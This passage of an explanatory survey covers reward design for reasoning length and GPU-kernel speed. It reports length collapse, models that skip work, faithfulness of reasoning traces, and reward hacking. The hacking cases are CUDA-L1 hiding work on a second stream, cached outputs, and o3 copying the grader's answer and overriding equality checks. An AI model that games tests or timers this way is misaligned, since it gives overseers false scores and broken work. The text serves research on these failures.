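Liu and colleagues then trained the same model with several more elaborate length penalties and kept the rest of the method. Each penalty traded accuracy against answer length, and none was best on both. The plain cap was competitive with the best of them and took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the cap.

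On a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, DLER cut average output length by 55%, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training problems being too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, but this gave up some of the reduction in length.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

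The two accounts mostly concern different failures. Liu and colleagues try to explain why models lose some accuracy under a cap, and Lee and colleagues why output shrinks until the model can hardly reason. The cap gives a wrong answer 0 at any length, and DLER also discards groups in which every attempt scored 0, so DLER's success is not evidence that training can safely rank wrong answers by length.

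They each identify the way GRPO scales rewards within each group as a cause. In the worked example with a penalty of 0.00001 per token, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation of about 0.4 would reduce the shortest answer's advantage from 1.27 to about 0.013. Batch-wide scaling should therefore remove most of the danger from groups in which every answer is wrong, even if the designer keeps the penalty.

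The accounts conflict over what a designer has to change. Lee and colleagues call it a mathematical necessity to stop penalising the length of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues think the choice of penalty matters little once the optimiser works well. An experiment that trains with a small penalty on wrong answers, keeps groups in which every answer is wrong, and divides by the standard deviation of the batch would help to separate these views.

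If all-wrong groups cause the collapse, the collapse should disappear in this run. If the steady pressure in mixed groups is enough to cause it, it should still happen, though perhaps later. If Liu and colleagues are right, accuracy should hold and the penalty should only shift the balance between accuracy and length. Neither paper reports this run.

The collapse at β = 0 gives some support to Liu and colleagues, since it happened under GRPO without any penalty on wrong answers. On current evidence, a penalty on wrong answers probably adds an avoidable risk and, because of GRPO's scaling, a much larger one than a small coefficient suggests.

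### Answers nine tokens long

Some models' output shrinks to almost nothing. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish length collapse, in which output shrinks while the reward keeps rising, from training collapse, in which both fall. A rising reward suggests that the optimiser has found a shortcut, while a falling reward suggests that training has broken down.

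Llama3.1-8B was trained separately with four rewards. The first rewarded only correctness, and the second added a term that varied with length along a cosine curve. The third, taken from Kimi k1.5, favoured answers that were short compared with others in their group. The fourth, introduced in the paper, used a separate model to score how concise a solution was, and counted that score only if the answer was correct. The table gives averages over five tests.

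| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 15.9% | 697 |
| Cosine | 9.5% | 9 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 13.3% | 98 |
| Conciseness of correct answers | 16.4% | 425 |

With the cosine reward, the model mostly gave bare answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 28.8% to 10.0%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The threshold from the first section explains why bare answers could earn more reward. Reasoning raised average accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points and took 688 more tokens, so bare answers would score higher under any simple penalty above about 0.00009 per token.

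The Kimi reward penalises a wrong answer only if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest attempts in its group. In the group of 100, 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, the two shorter failures tie and the two longer ones lose reward. The midpoint moves down as the attempts get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues at every length, even though the rule seems safer than penalising every token.

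The same cosine reward did much less damage to Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model. Its average output fell from 745 tokens to 463 and its accuracy from 39.3% to 33.7%. Llama failed most problems, so it probably produced more all-wrong groups, and it also had less accuracy to lose by not reasoning. The results don't show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

Drastically shortening answers does not always reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. With a reward for correctness only, it averaged 2,763 tokens and 9.4% accuracy. With the Kimi reward, it averaged 23 tokens and 10.0% accuracy. The long reasoning had not been helping, so dropping it saved tokens without reducing accuracy, although accuracy was low under both rewards.

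### Search queries that only sound right

A collapse can be harder to notice when the task has no single correct answer. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping-app model that predicts a customer's next search from recent clicks, searches and purchases. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before the query. The report warns that a plain length penalty doesn't distinguish a short answer to an easy case from a guess at a popular query that ignores the customer's history.

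The comparison covers several rewards, each used to train the same starting model with GRPO. Serious failures in the table include empty queries and products with no basis in the customer's history.

| Length penalty | Query quality | Answers with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 92.0% | 52 | 8.5% |
| None | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 | 3.6% |
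| On every answer | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 | 10.5% |
| On acceptable queries, above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 | 3.0% |
| Scaled by quality, with a budget for each input | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 | 1.6% |

With a penalty on every answer, the model stopped reasoning and ended up slightly worse than before training. The early results were misleading, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. At one point the model reached 72.8% quality with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, which would have looked like an excellent saving in tokens.

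The penalised model's queries still read well, scoring 0.81 for expression, compared with 0.76 for the model trained without a length penalty. But they scored only 0.39 for fitting the customer's behaviour, compared with 0.76. The team had expected trouble because the model might guess a popular query, and these scores don't show how often it did. They do show that the model learned to write plausible queries with weak support in the customer's history, which a grader that judged only fluency would have passed.

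At one stage of the decline, the model's reasoning was a single token. The team tested whether that token held compressed reasoning. Removing it lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a token from another example made almost no difference. It apparently served as a marker between the reasoning and the query.

The repair in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* resembles a length penalty applied only to correct answers. Only queries above a quality threshold can lose reward for length, and only for tokens over a budget, so a group of bad queries gives the model no reason to write less. The full version sets the budget from the shorter acceptable answers to the same input and multiplies quality by an efficiency factor, so that brevity can't make up for a poor query. The first repaired version changed both the threshold and the budget, so the comparison can't show which mattered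 more. The quality scores depend partly on a language model that helped set the training reward, which may inflate the trained versions' scores.

### Collapse without a length penalty

Reasoning can shrink even without a length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* reports such a case from Netflix, where researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user's query was sensitive. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer matched a human judgement.

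After about 70 training steps, the outputs began to shorten sharply. On the sensitivity task, average length fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. On another task, length fell from about 280 tokens to 150 and the score from 0.539 to 0.519. By these averages the reasoning roughly halved in length, although the researchers describe it as heading towards zero.

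They explain that the model could earn as much reward, and improve faster, by guessing the label directly. With only two possible answers, a guess is right fairly often, and a written argument about a matter of taste may not raise the odds by much. This is the extreme case of the threshold from the first section. When reasoning adds nothing to the score, the model has no incentive to keep it, even if the penalty is zero.

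GRPO can also favour short answers when the reward does not. It normally averages each attempt's update over that attempt's tokens, so each token in a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. The Netflix researchers tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation, but the score on the sensitivity task was still only 0.758. The mechanism in the all-wrong example therefore can't explain the whole decline. Mistral-7B improved on all four tasks with every method they tried, so the decline depends on the model as well as the task.

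The remedy in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* was to reward longer reasoning instead of penalising it. Only correct answers earned the bonus, which applied up to a target length. Reasoning length rose to about 980 tokens and the F1 score to 0.851. When wrong answers could also earn the bonus, the model reached almost the same length with coherent filler and scored only 0.760. Applying the length term only to correct answers seems to help whether the designer wants more reasoning or less.

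Lee and colleagues found a harmless example of the same drift. When they rewarded correctness alone, output on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091 and accuracy stayed at 88.8%. Some of the 62% reduction they report for ACOER would probably have happened without any length reward. A fair test of a length penalty compares it with training on correctness alone as well as with the untrained model.

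In one anecdote, a model trained to write 20-character summaries ended up producing 256 tokens of random numbers. This was failed optimisation rather than specification gaming, because the output was far longer than the target and so did badly on the quantity that the reward measured.

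## Language models that stay correct but skip work

A length penalty can greatly shorten a model's output without lowering its test scores, as the hard cap in DLER did. But on mathematics problems the grader checks only the final answer, so a good score can't show whether the model has dropped something else users wanted, such as an explanation.

In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of this kind in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty on about 2,400 of the math problems used with that penalty. They then tested it on tasks the reward had not covered, including proofreading and editing code.

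### What the reward protects

The first section described this reward in words. As a formula, it is

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. z is the attempt's length minus the average length of the correct attempts at the same problem, all divided by the standard deviation of those correct attempts' lengths. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1.

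At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. A correct answer always earns at least 0.6, the floor against guessing described in the first section.

With this floor, working through a four-option problem is always better than guessing if it succeeds more than 42% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about one time in 1,000, and working through the problem is better even if it succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

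The floor gives less protection against small losses of accuracy. An attempt of average length that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 0.8p, while one that is a standard deviation shorter and right with probability q has an expected reward of 0.89q. The shorter attempt therefore has the higher expected reward unless shortening loses over 10% of the correct answers. At α = 0.1, this limit is about 2%. Once the model has shortened its answers, the average length falls too, so the model can again increase its reward by giving up a little accuracy for shorter answers.

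Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting where the model can assign any probability to any response and every problem has at least one correct response. The model that earns the most reward then always gives the shortest correct response. But if the grader checks only the final answer, that response is the answer with no working. A real model keeps its working only because it needs it to reach the answer, and nothing in the reward preserves steps just because they would help a reader.

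Both projects also skipped GRPO's usual step of dividing by each group's standard deviation. When Arora and Zanette restored it, outputs shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, as expected from the previous section's explanation of length collapse.

Qwen3-4B's output fell to about 15% of its original length, and the two researchers saw no collapse in their runs, though they found it hard to shorten the output further without damaging the model's abilities. They checked accuracy by giving each saved version of the model one attempt at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. A score of around 65% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so this check would have revealed a collapse but could easily have missed a loss of five points.

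### Savings on easy problems

Much of the work these models skip is unnecessary. Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1. Before training with a length penalty (α = 0.4), it wrote more than a page, including Roman numerals, Boolean algebra and the axioms of arithmetic. After training, its reasoning took three sentences.

The table shows the same model's accuracy and average token count on three mathematics tests, from easiest to hardest. The figures come from an early version of the paper.

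| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

The savings described in the first section came at α = 0.1. At α = 0.4, the model cut 93% of its tokens on GSM8K and lost ten points of accuracy. AIME accuracy fell by about four points, which is within the noise for a test of 30 problems. The largest losses were on the easier tests, where the model cut the largest share of its output. These losses are about as large as the trade described above would allow, but that calculation is too simple to explain them.

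Outputs also got shorter at α = 0, where there is no length penalty. Arora and Zanette trace this to the averaging over tokens described in the previous section. When they removed the averaging, training left the length unchanged.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to save tokens mainly where answers were already short in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. Their reward is 1 + α/√length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At α = 4, cutting a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 raises the reward by 0.07, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. They trained only on GSM8K. On that test, their 7-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME, its outputs shortened by 29% with no loss of accuracy.

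Reasoning models normally put their reasoning in a marked thinking section before the answer. The original model did this every time. After training, the section appeared in only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K and 162 of 500 on MATH-500, but in all 30 on AIME. This surprised Ling and colleagues, but they consider it the behaviour they wanted, since the model seems to skip the section on problems it can solve without it.

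The trained model can leave out the thinking section and still work a problem out in its answer. In one GSM8K problem, two people have earned $83 and $91 towards a goal of $200. The original model calculated the remaining $26 in its thinking section and again in its answer, using 265 tokens. The trained model wrote both steps of the calculation once, in 54 tokens. The penalty counts the whole response, so moving the working to the answer didn't reduce it, and the saving came from writing less overall. However, someone who reads only the thinking section would not see any of the working.

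The saving still depends on the size of the penalty. When Ling and colleagues raised α from 8 to 10, the same model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.9% on MATH-500 and from 50.7% to 42.3% on AIME.

Another design, from *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the penalty per token by the share of the model's attempts that solved the problem, so extra tokens are penalized more on problems the model solves more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used about half as many tokens at similar accuracy. It used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. It also used 5.35 times as many tokens per problem on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before this training.

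A higher ratio is only partly evidence of good judgement. Xiang and colleagues ranked problems by how often each model solved them, and reasoning models tend to write more when they fail, so some of the extra tokens on hard problems probably came from long failed attempts. A penalty that ignores difficulty also produced a ratio nearly as high. A model that Arora and Zanette trained with such a penalty, at α = 0.2, had a ratio of 4.57, although it started from a different base model.

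Xiang and colleagues use GRPO and apply their penalty to wrong answers as well as correct ones, a combination that Lee and colleagues warn against. The penalty caused no collapse, but training lasted only 100 steps. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the runs that later collapsed still looked healthy at step 400.

Shortening responses can also do harm that the usual accuracy score, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, doesn't measure. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also measured how often a model's most common answer was right. This accuracy kept improving with length even in settings where single-answer accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore lose accuracy by choosing the length that is best for a single answer.

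### Skimmed text and missing methods

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model recited the text, checking each word, and was right in 94% of attempts. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

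The model chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. It could still do the slower check, and it went back to checking every word when the researchers asked it to think step by step.

With 100 attempts per model, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 45. But the gap comes from one text with one mistake. The baseline is also the model before any training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of training on mathematics.

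The training reward would not have favoured skimming on this text, because a wrong count earns nothing. It could favour skimming on a more realistic set of texts. Suppose nine texts in ten contain no errors. A model that skims and always reports none is right 90% of the time. If a full check is right 94% of the time but is two standard deviations longer, skimming earns an average reward of about 0.80 and the full check about 0.67. The model would learn to report no errors without looking for them.

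In the other task, the model received the code of a class (a bundle of related functions called methods). It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the complete result. The researchers ran their most heavily penalised model 50 times on each problem. That model had trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

On two of the problems, its success rate dropped sharply. The model wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped just before where the old method had been, leaving out the methods that followed. None of those methods used the moved function, so the model only needed to copy them. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, performance recovered fully.

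They call this a nuanced form of laziness, because the model made every important change and left out only code it had to copy. The omission matters little to a programmer who merges the changes by hand, but a tool that replaces the old file with the model's output would delete working code. The request was for the complete code, so even on a generous reading, the model did not do what it was asked.

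Neither shortcut fits the definition of specification gaming very well. The model's training contained only mathematics, so training never rewarded them, and both made the model fail the test. They look more like habits carried over from training. Leaving out the later methods would become specification gaming if a designer trained a model on refactoring with tests that never ran those methods, because a shortened class would pass and the length penalty would favour it.

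It probably matters here that the penalty covered the final answer as well as the reasoning. After a long solution to a mathematics problem, the text around the final answer mostly repeats the reasoning, so the model can cut it harmlessly. In a coding task, however, the answer is what the user wants. Penalizing only the reasoning would remove the direct incentive to shorten the code, but the model could then reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer.

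The researchers used a language model to judge answers to 100 ordinary chat prompts, and found about the same amount of confusion, false claims and missing information whether or not the models had been trained with the penalty. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the penalised models refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often. Judging by the reported margins, blunt refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and between 3 and 8 points for two other models. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, so the penalty mostly removed explanations from refusals.

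### Whether short traces still state what drove the answer

The model's reasoning showed no sign of the missing methods. A language model that read only the reasoning traces could not tell which attempts would leave code out. Researchers disagree about whether length penalties make traces less faithful, meaning less accurate about what led to the answer.

In the usual faithfulness test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted option in which the model acknowledges the hint in its trace.

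According to the two researchers, Arora and Zanette found that this rate fell as the length penalty rose. The two researchers say the original test searched for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. In their own test, a language model read each trace and decided whether it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model notes the professor's view, writes that it should think for itself and then picks the professor's option, its trace passes the keyword test but fails the stricter one.

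On the stricter test, faithfulness rose with the penalty in Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained. When the researchers counted mere mentions instead, their results matched the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one model version. The choice of measure therefore seems to account for most of the disagreement.

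A model can mention the hint less often after training while openly relying on it more often. Suppose that out of 100 switched answers, 60 traces originally mention the hint and 20 of those rely on it openly. After training, 45 mention it and 35 of those rely on it openly. Mentions might fall because a shorter trace has less room for remarks that don't contribute to the answer.

The stricter measure comes closer to capturing what drove the answer, but it depends on a judge's reading of the text. Results also varied a lot with the hint's position in the prompt. Both measures exclude cases where the model kept its original answer, so a change in the rate may partly reflect a difference in which questions the model switches its answer on.

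Shorter traces explain only part of the rise in faithfulness. The researchers took the original model's faithfulness rate at each length and calculated what the overall rate would have been if only the lengths had changed, which left about 59% of the increase unexplained. At any given length, the models with a stronger penalty were more faithful, and the researchers found no convincing explanation. In every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness was highest at a moderate length, so a stronger penalty could make traces shorter than that and reverse the gain.

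The researchers also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant influence, phrasing the question both positively and negatively to cancel any general tendency to say yes. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, penalised models were more likely to report using it. This remained true when a penalised model was given a trace that the original model had written.

This evidence comes only from planted hints in multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. It gives little reason to expect a penalised model's output to include an account of the work it skipped, since the refactoring traces included none.

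### Loopholes that take less reasoning than the task

If cheating takes fewer tokens than solving a problem, a length penalty makes cheating more attractive. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning a model needs to exploit a loophole. They used no length penalty and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it passed the grader and 0 if it failed.

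Researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. A programming grader accepted any solution that contained the keyword "else". The models learned to use these loopholes. When the researchers changed the disguised answer to a wrong one, a model that had learned to copy it got the problem wrong.

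Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning a model needed by cutting its trace off at several points, forcing it to answer and recording the average reward at each point. Their score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept, which is close to the mean of those rewards. If the trace is cut at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, a model that works the problem out might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.36. A model that copies the answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, averaging 0.92.

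The score rose sharply once a model began to use a loophole and stayed low for models trained without one. Trace length showed no such difference. Models that could have answered almost immediately still wrote out full solutions. One model calculated 115,200 and then added a minus sign to satisfy the faulty grader.

A model can score high without cheating. If it knows the answer to an easy problem from the start, it will also earn the reward early, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that needlessly long reasoning on such problems can inflate the score. By this measure, the unnecessary page about 1 + 1 would look much like a copied answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each model with its own score before training.

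Qwen2.5-7B learned a loophole more slowly when exploiting it took more effort. It reached almost the full reward within a few training steps when the prompt contained the answer, such as 12. Learning took longer when the prompt gave a calculation instead, such as 3 × 3 + 3, and longer still when the calculation had more steps. The model eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version. The loopholes were designed to be easy, so the experiment can't show that loopholes usually take less effort than the task.

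The reward at the start of this section does not protect against loopholes like these, because the grader marks the copied answer correct. Suppose eight attempts at a problem all pass, four by copying the answer in 50 tokens and four by solving the problem in 1,000. Without a length penalty, all eight earn 1 and training favors neither kind. At α = 0.4, the copied answers earn 0.89 and the full solutions 0.71. Penalizing length only in correct answers keeps a model from gaining by bare guesses that the grader usually rejects, but it makes training favor accepted shortcuts over full solutions.

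That is a prediction from the formula, since the models in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* were trained without a length penalty. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still stopped writing a reasoning trace when trained with the grader that accepted any program containing "else".

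## Code rewarded for running fast

Researchers planted the loopholes in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, but models that write code for graphics processors (GPUs) have found unintended ones. Many of these are in how a benchmark measures running time, which is easier to manipulate than a token count. Developers still have a good reason to reward speed, because faster GPU code makes AI models cheaper to train and run.

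A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, or in Triton, a simpler language. Most researchers build neural networks with PyTorch, a library that comes with ready-made kernels. In a typical task, a model receives a short piece of PyTorch code, such as a matrix multiplication, and has to write a kernel that produces the same output faster.

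### How a benchmark scores a kernel

The usual benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks at its three main levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. It scores a program in roughly four steps:

1. Run the program and the PyTorch reference on the same random inputs.
2. Check that every number in the program's output is within a small tolerance of the reference's.
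3. Time both programs.
4. Divide the reference's time by the program's time to get the speed-up.

A program that takes 1 millisecond when the reference takes 2 has a speed-up of 2×. One extreme result can distort the average speed-up across many tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reduces this effect in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by using the geometric mean. If four speed-ups are 1×, 1×, 1× and 100×, the ordinary mean is 25.75×, the geometric mean is about 3.2× and the median is 1×.

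Speed can also be a training reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model with the reward

r = t_ref / t

where t_ref is the reference's running time and t is the program's. A program with the wrong output earns 0, so failing quickly gains nothing, as with a correct-only penalty.

A reward equal to the reference time divided by the kernel's measured time has no upper limit, unlike one that subtracts a penalty for time. Suppose the reference takes 2 milliseconds. A kernel that really takes 1.4 milliseconds earns 1.43, while one that manipulates the timer so that it records 0.02 milliseconds earns 100. If the reward were 1 minus 0.25 per millisecond, the first kernel would earn 0.65 and the second 0.995.

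The ratio also encourages copying the reference. A copy is always correct and earns about 1. An attempt at a faster kernel that works with probability p and runs s times as fast earns ps on average, so it beats copying only if p is above 1/s. For a speed-up of 1.4×, the attempt has to work more than 71% of the time. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes copying as an easy way for a model to collect reward without learning to write kernels.

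Requiring each program to contain a kernel doesn't ensure that the kernel does the calculation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of reward hacking that appeared during reinforcement learning, and several only make a program look as if it uses its own kernel. Some programs defined a kernel and never called it, or ran one and ignored the result. Others used a library for the calculation and a kernel only to copy the answer.

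### Ways to look fast

A program can also get a speed-up that isn't real. The table gives the main ways.

| Fault | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Stale or reused output | Returns an answer saved from an earlier run, or memory that still holds the reference's answer |
| Work outside the timed region | Runs the calculation where the timer doesn't record it, or delays it until the timer has stopped |
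| Inputs that are too narrow | Takes a shortcut that works only for the sizes or values in the tests |
| Altered timing | Changes the timer or a function that the timer depends on |

Stale outputs and narrow inputs let a program pass the check without doing the required computation. The other two faults distort the measurement of the resources a program uses. For example, GenProg produced programs that slept, using almost no processor time but never finishing.

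Random variation in timing can produce a false speed-up even if the program doesn't exploit the test. The same program takes a different time on each run, so a search that keeps the fastest of many results tends to keep lucky measurements. Li and colleagues therefore gave each test its own GPU, ran the reference and the new program in random order, and spent 30 minutes on each new program. They repeated the test on a second GPU if the speed-up was above 3×.

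### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels automatically. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

Typical speed-ups were much smaller. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those tasks and 1.34× on all 250. The speed-ups of 50× or more were for operations such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

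Sakana's system prompted existing language models to write kernels, tested the results, and put up to five correct ones in the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest. It selected programs for speed, much as genetic programming selects them for fitness, but it did not train the models. An exploit that one model found by chance could still spread, because later prompts might include it as an example of a fast kernel.

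A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and helped show that the system had cheated. Sakana issued a correction within days of the announcement. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the correction as saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in "a number of cases". The amended paper says "a small percentage of cases". Neither gives a figure, so the correction doesn't show how much of the claimed speed came from the exploit.

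In a September 2025 follow-up from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they left out tasks with known flaws. Some of the flawed tasks had outputs so close to zero that almost any answer would fall within the tolerance. In others, the output hardly depended on the input, or the reference did unnecessary work.

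The fall from 3.13× to 1.49× cannot be attributed to cheating alone. Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the reference inefficient, and a kernel that beats an inefficient reference may be sound.

They published two of the kernels they regard as cheating. One multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. It runs 51 times as fast as the reference code because it skips the zeros, which the reference multiplies. It gives the right answer for any input, and Li and colleagues count a 64× speed-up on the same task among CUDA-L1's successes. The kernel would save time for anyone who actually used the reference code, but a programmer could get most of that saving by rewriting the PyTorch code, without a new kernel.

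The other kernel appeared to run about 124 times as fast as its reference. The task includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same for every input. The kernel returns that constant. Both kernels are correct and the problem is the poor choice of tasks, so more test inputs would not have caught either one.

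### CUDA-L1 and the second stream

CUDA-L1 is better evidence of what a speed reward teaches, because Li and colleagues changed the model's weights in response to measured speed. They first fine-tuned a language model on correct CUDA code, then trained it on its own successful programs, without regard to speed. In the last stage they used GRPO, the method behind most of the length-penalty experiments, with the speed-up as the reward. The prompts in this stage included earlier programs and their speed-ups.

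The model learned to exploit the timer. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench recorded the start and end times on the main stream only. If a program put its work on a second stream, the main stream had almost nothing to do, so the end time was recorded almost immediately. KernelBench waited for every stream to finish only after recording the end time, so the output was complete when the grader checked it, but the measured time left out most of the work.

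Suppose the reference takes 1.8 milliseconds. A program that also takes 1.8 milliseconds, but does its work on a second stream while the timed main stream finishes in 0.1 milliseconds, is credited with an 18× speed-up despite being no faster.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this flaw, which led to an overall speed-up of about 18×. DeepReinforce's own blog post, *CUDA-L1*, calls the 18× speed-ups "entirely fake". The original abstract of the *CUDA-L1* paper claimed an average speed-up of 17.7× and a peak of 449×, but the corrected paper gives an average of 3.12×, a median of 1.42× and a peak of 120×.

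Li and colleagues give no count from before the speed training, so the figure of 82 programs doesn't show how many would have used a second stream without the speed reward. Streams are also a legitimate way to make code faster. But the reward was much larger for a program that used a second stream as these 82 did, so GRPO would have made similar programs more likely.

A false speed-up also harms what the model learns from legitimate programs. In a group of four correct programs with speed-ups of 1.0×, 1.1×, 1.4× and a false 18×, the advantages under GRPO are −0.60, −0.59, −0.55 and +1.73. Training makes the 1.4× program less likely, although it is the best real improvement in the group, and penalizes it almost as much as the program with no speed-up.

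The model found other exploits too:

- It returned an object that looked like an output but held only instructions for calculating it. The calculation ran later, when the grader compared the answers. Users on GitHub discovered this one.
- It stored each answer under the memory address of its input. When a new input had the same address, the program returned the old answer, which was occasionally close enough to pass.
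- It reduced settings such as the batch size, so that the program had less to calculate.

Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the timing exploit. They changed the grader to wait for the extra streams before recording the end time, and to reject outputs that were not ordinary, fully stored results. A second language model used a database of known exploits to examine any program whose reward jumped.

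They also limited extreme rewards to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This reduces the influence of a single huge speed-up, but a false 18× speed-up would still rank above the honest programs in its group, so the model can't learn to avoid exploits from this limit.

The model also seems to have learned something useful from the speed reward. The table shows corrected results on all 250 tasks. The last column counts the tasks on which the program ran more than 1% faster than the reference.

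| System | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up | Faster programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with evolutionary search, no training | 1.41× | 1.17× | 162 |
| CUDA-L1 before the speed reward | 1.36× | 1.09× | 175 |
| Speed reward with plain GRPO | 2.41× | 1.33× | 207 |
| Speed reward with earlier programs in the prompt | 3.12× | 1.42× | 226 |

The median is more reliable than the mean here because a single program with a 120× speed-up adds 0.48 to the average over 250 tasks, and the set still includes tasks with wasteful references, such as the diagonal matrix task. One outside tester reported on the paper's Hugging Face page that speed-ups on five randomly chosen problems were below 1.5× after he fixed the timing and removed standard PyTorch features that the reference had not been allowed to use. The sample is small, but his result fits the corrected median better than the original average.

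### Models that were only asked to be fast

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar exploits by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR gave o3 programming and research tasks, some scored by running time, and looked for cheating. It did not train the model or reward it for its scores.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel. Its program searched the grader's running code, found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU. In another case, o3 returned an almost empty object and replaced the equality test so that any comparison with that object was true.

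The table shows how often METR found cheating. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST is a larger set of mostly software tasks.

| Task | Runs with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel, scored by running time | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Optimize LLM Foundry, scored by running time | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Rust contest problems, not timed | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| All RE-Bench runs counted | 39 of 128 | 30% |
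| HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

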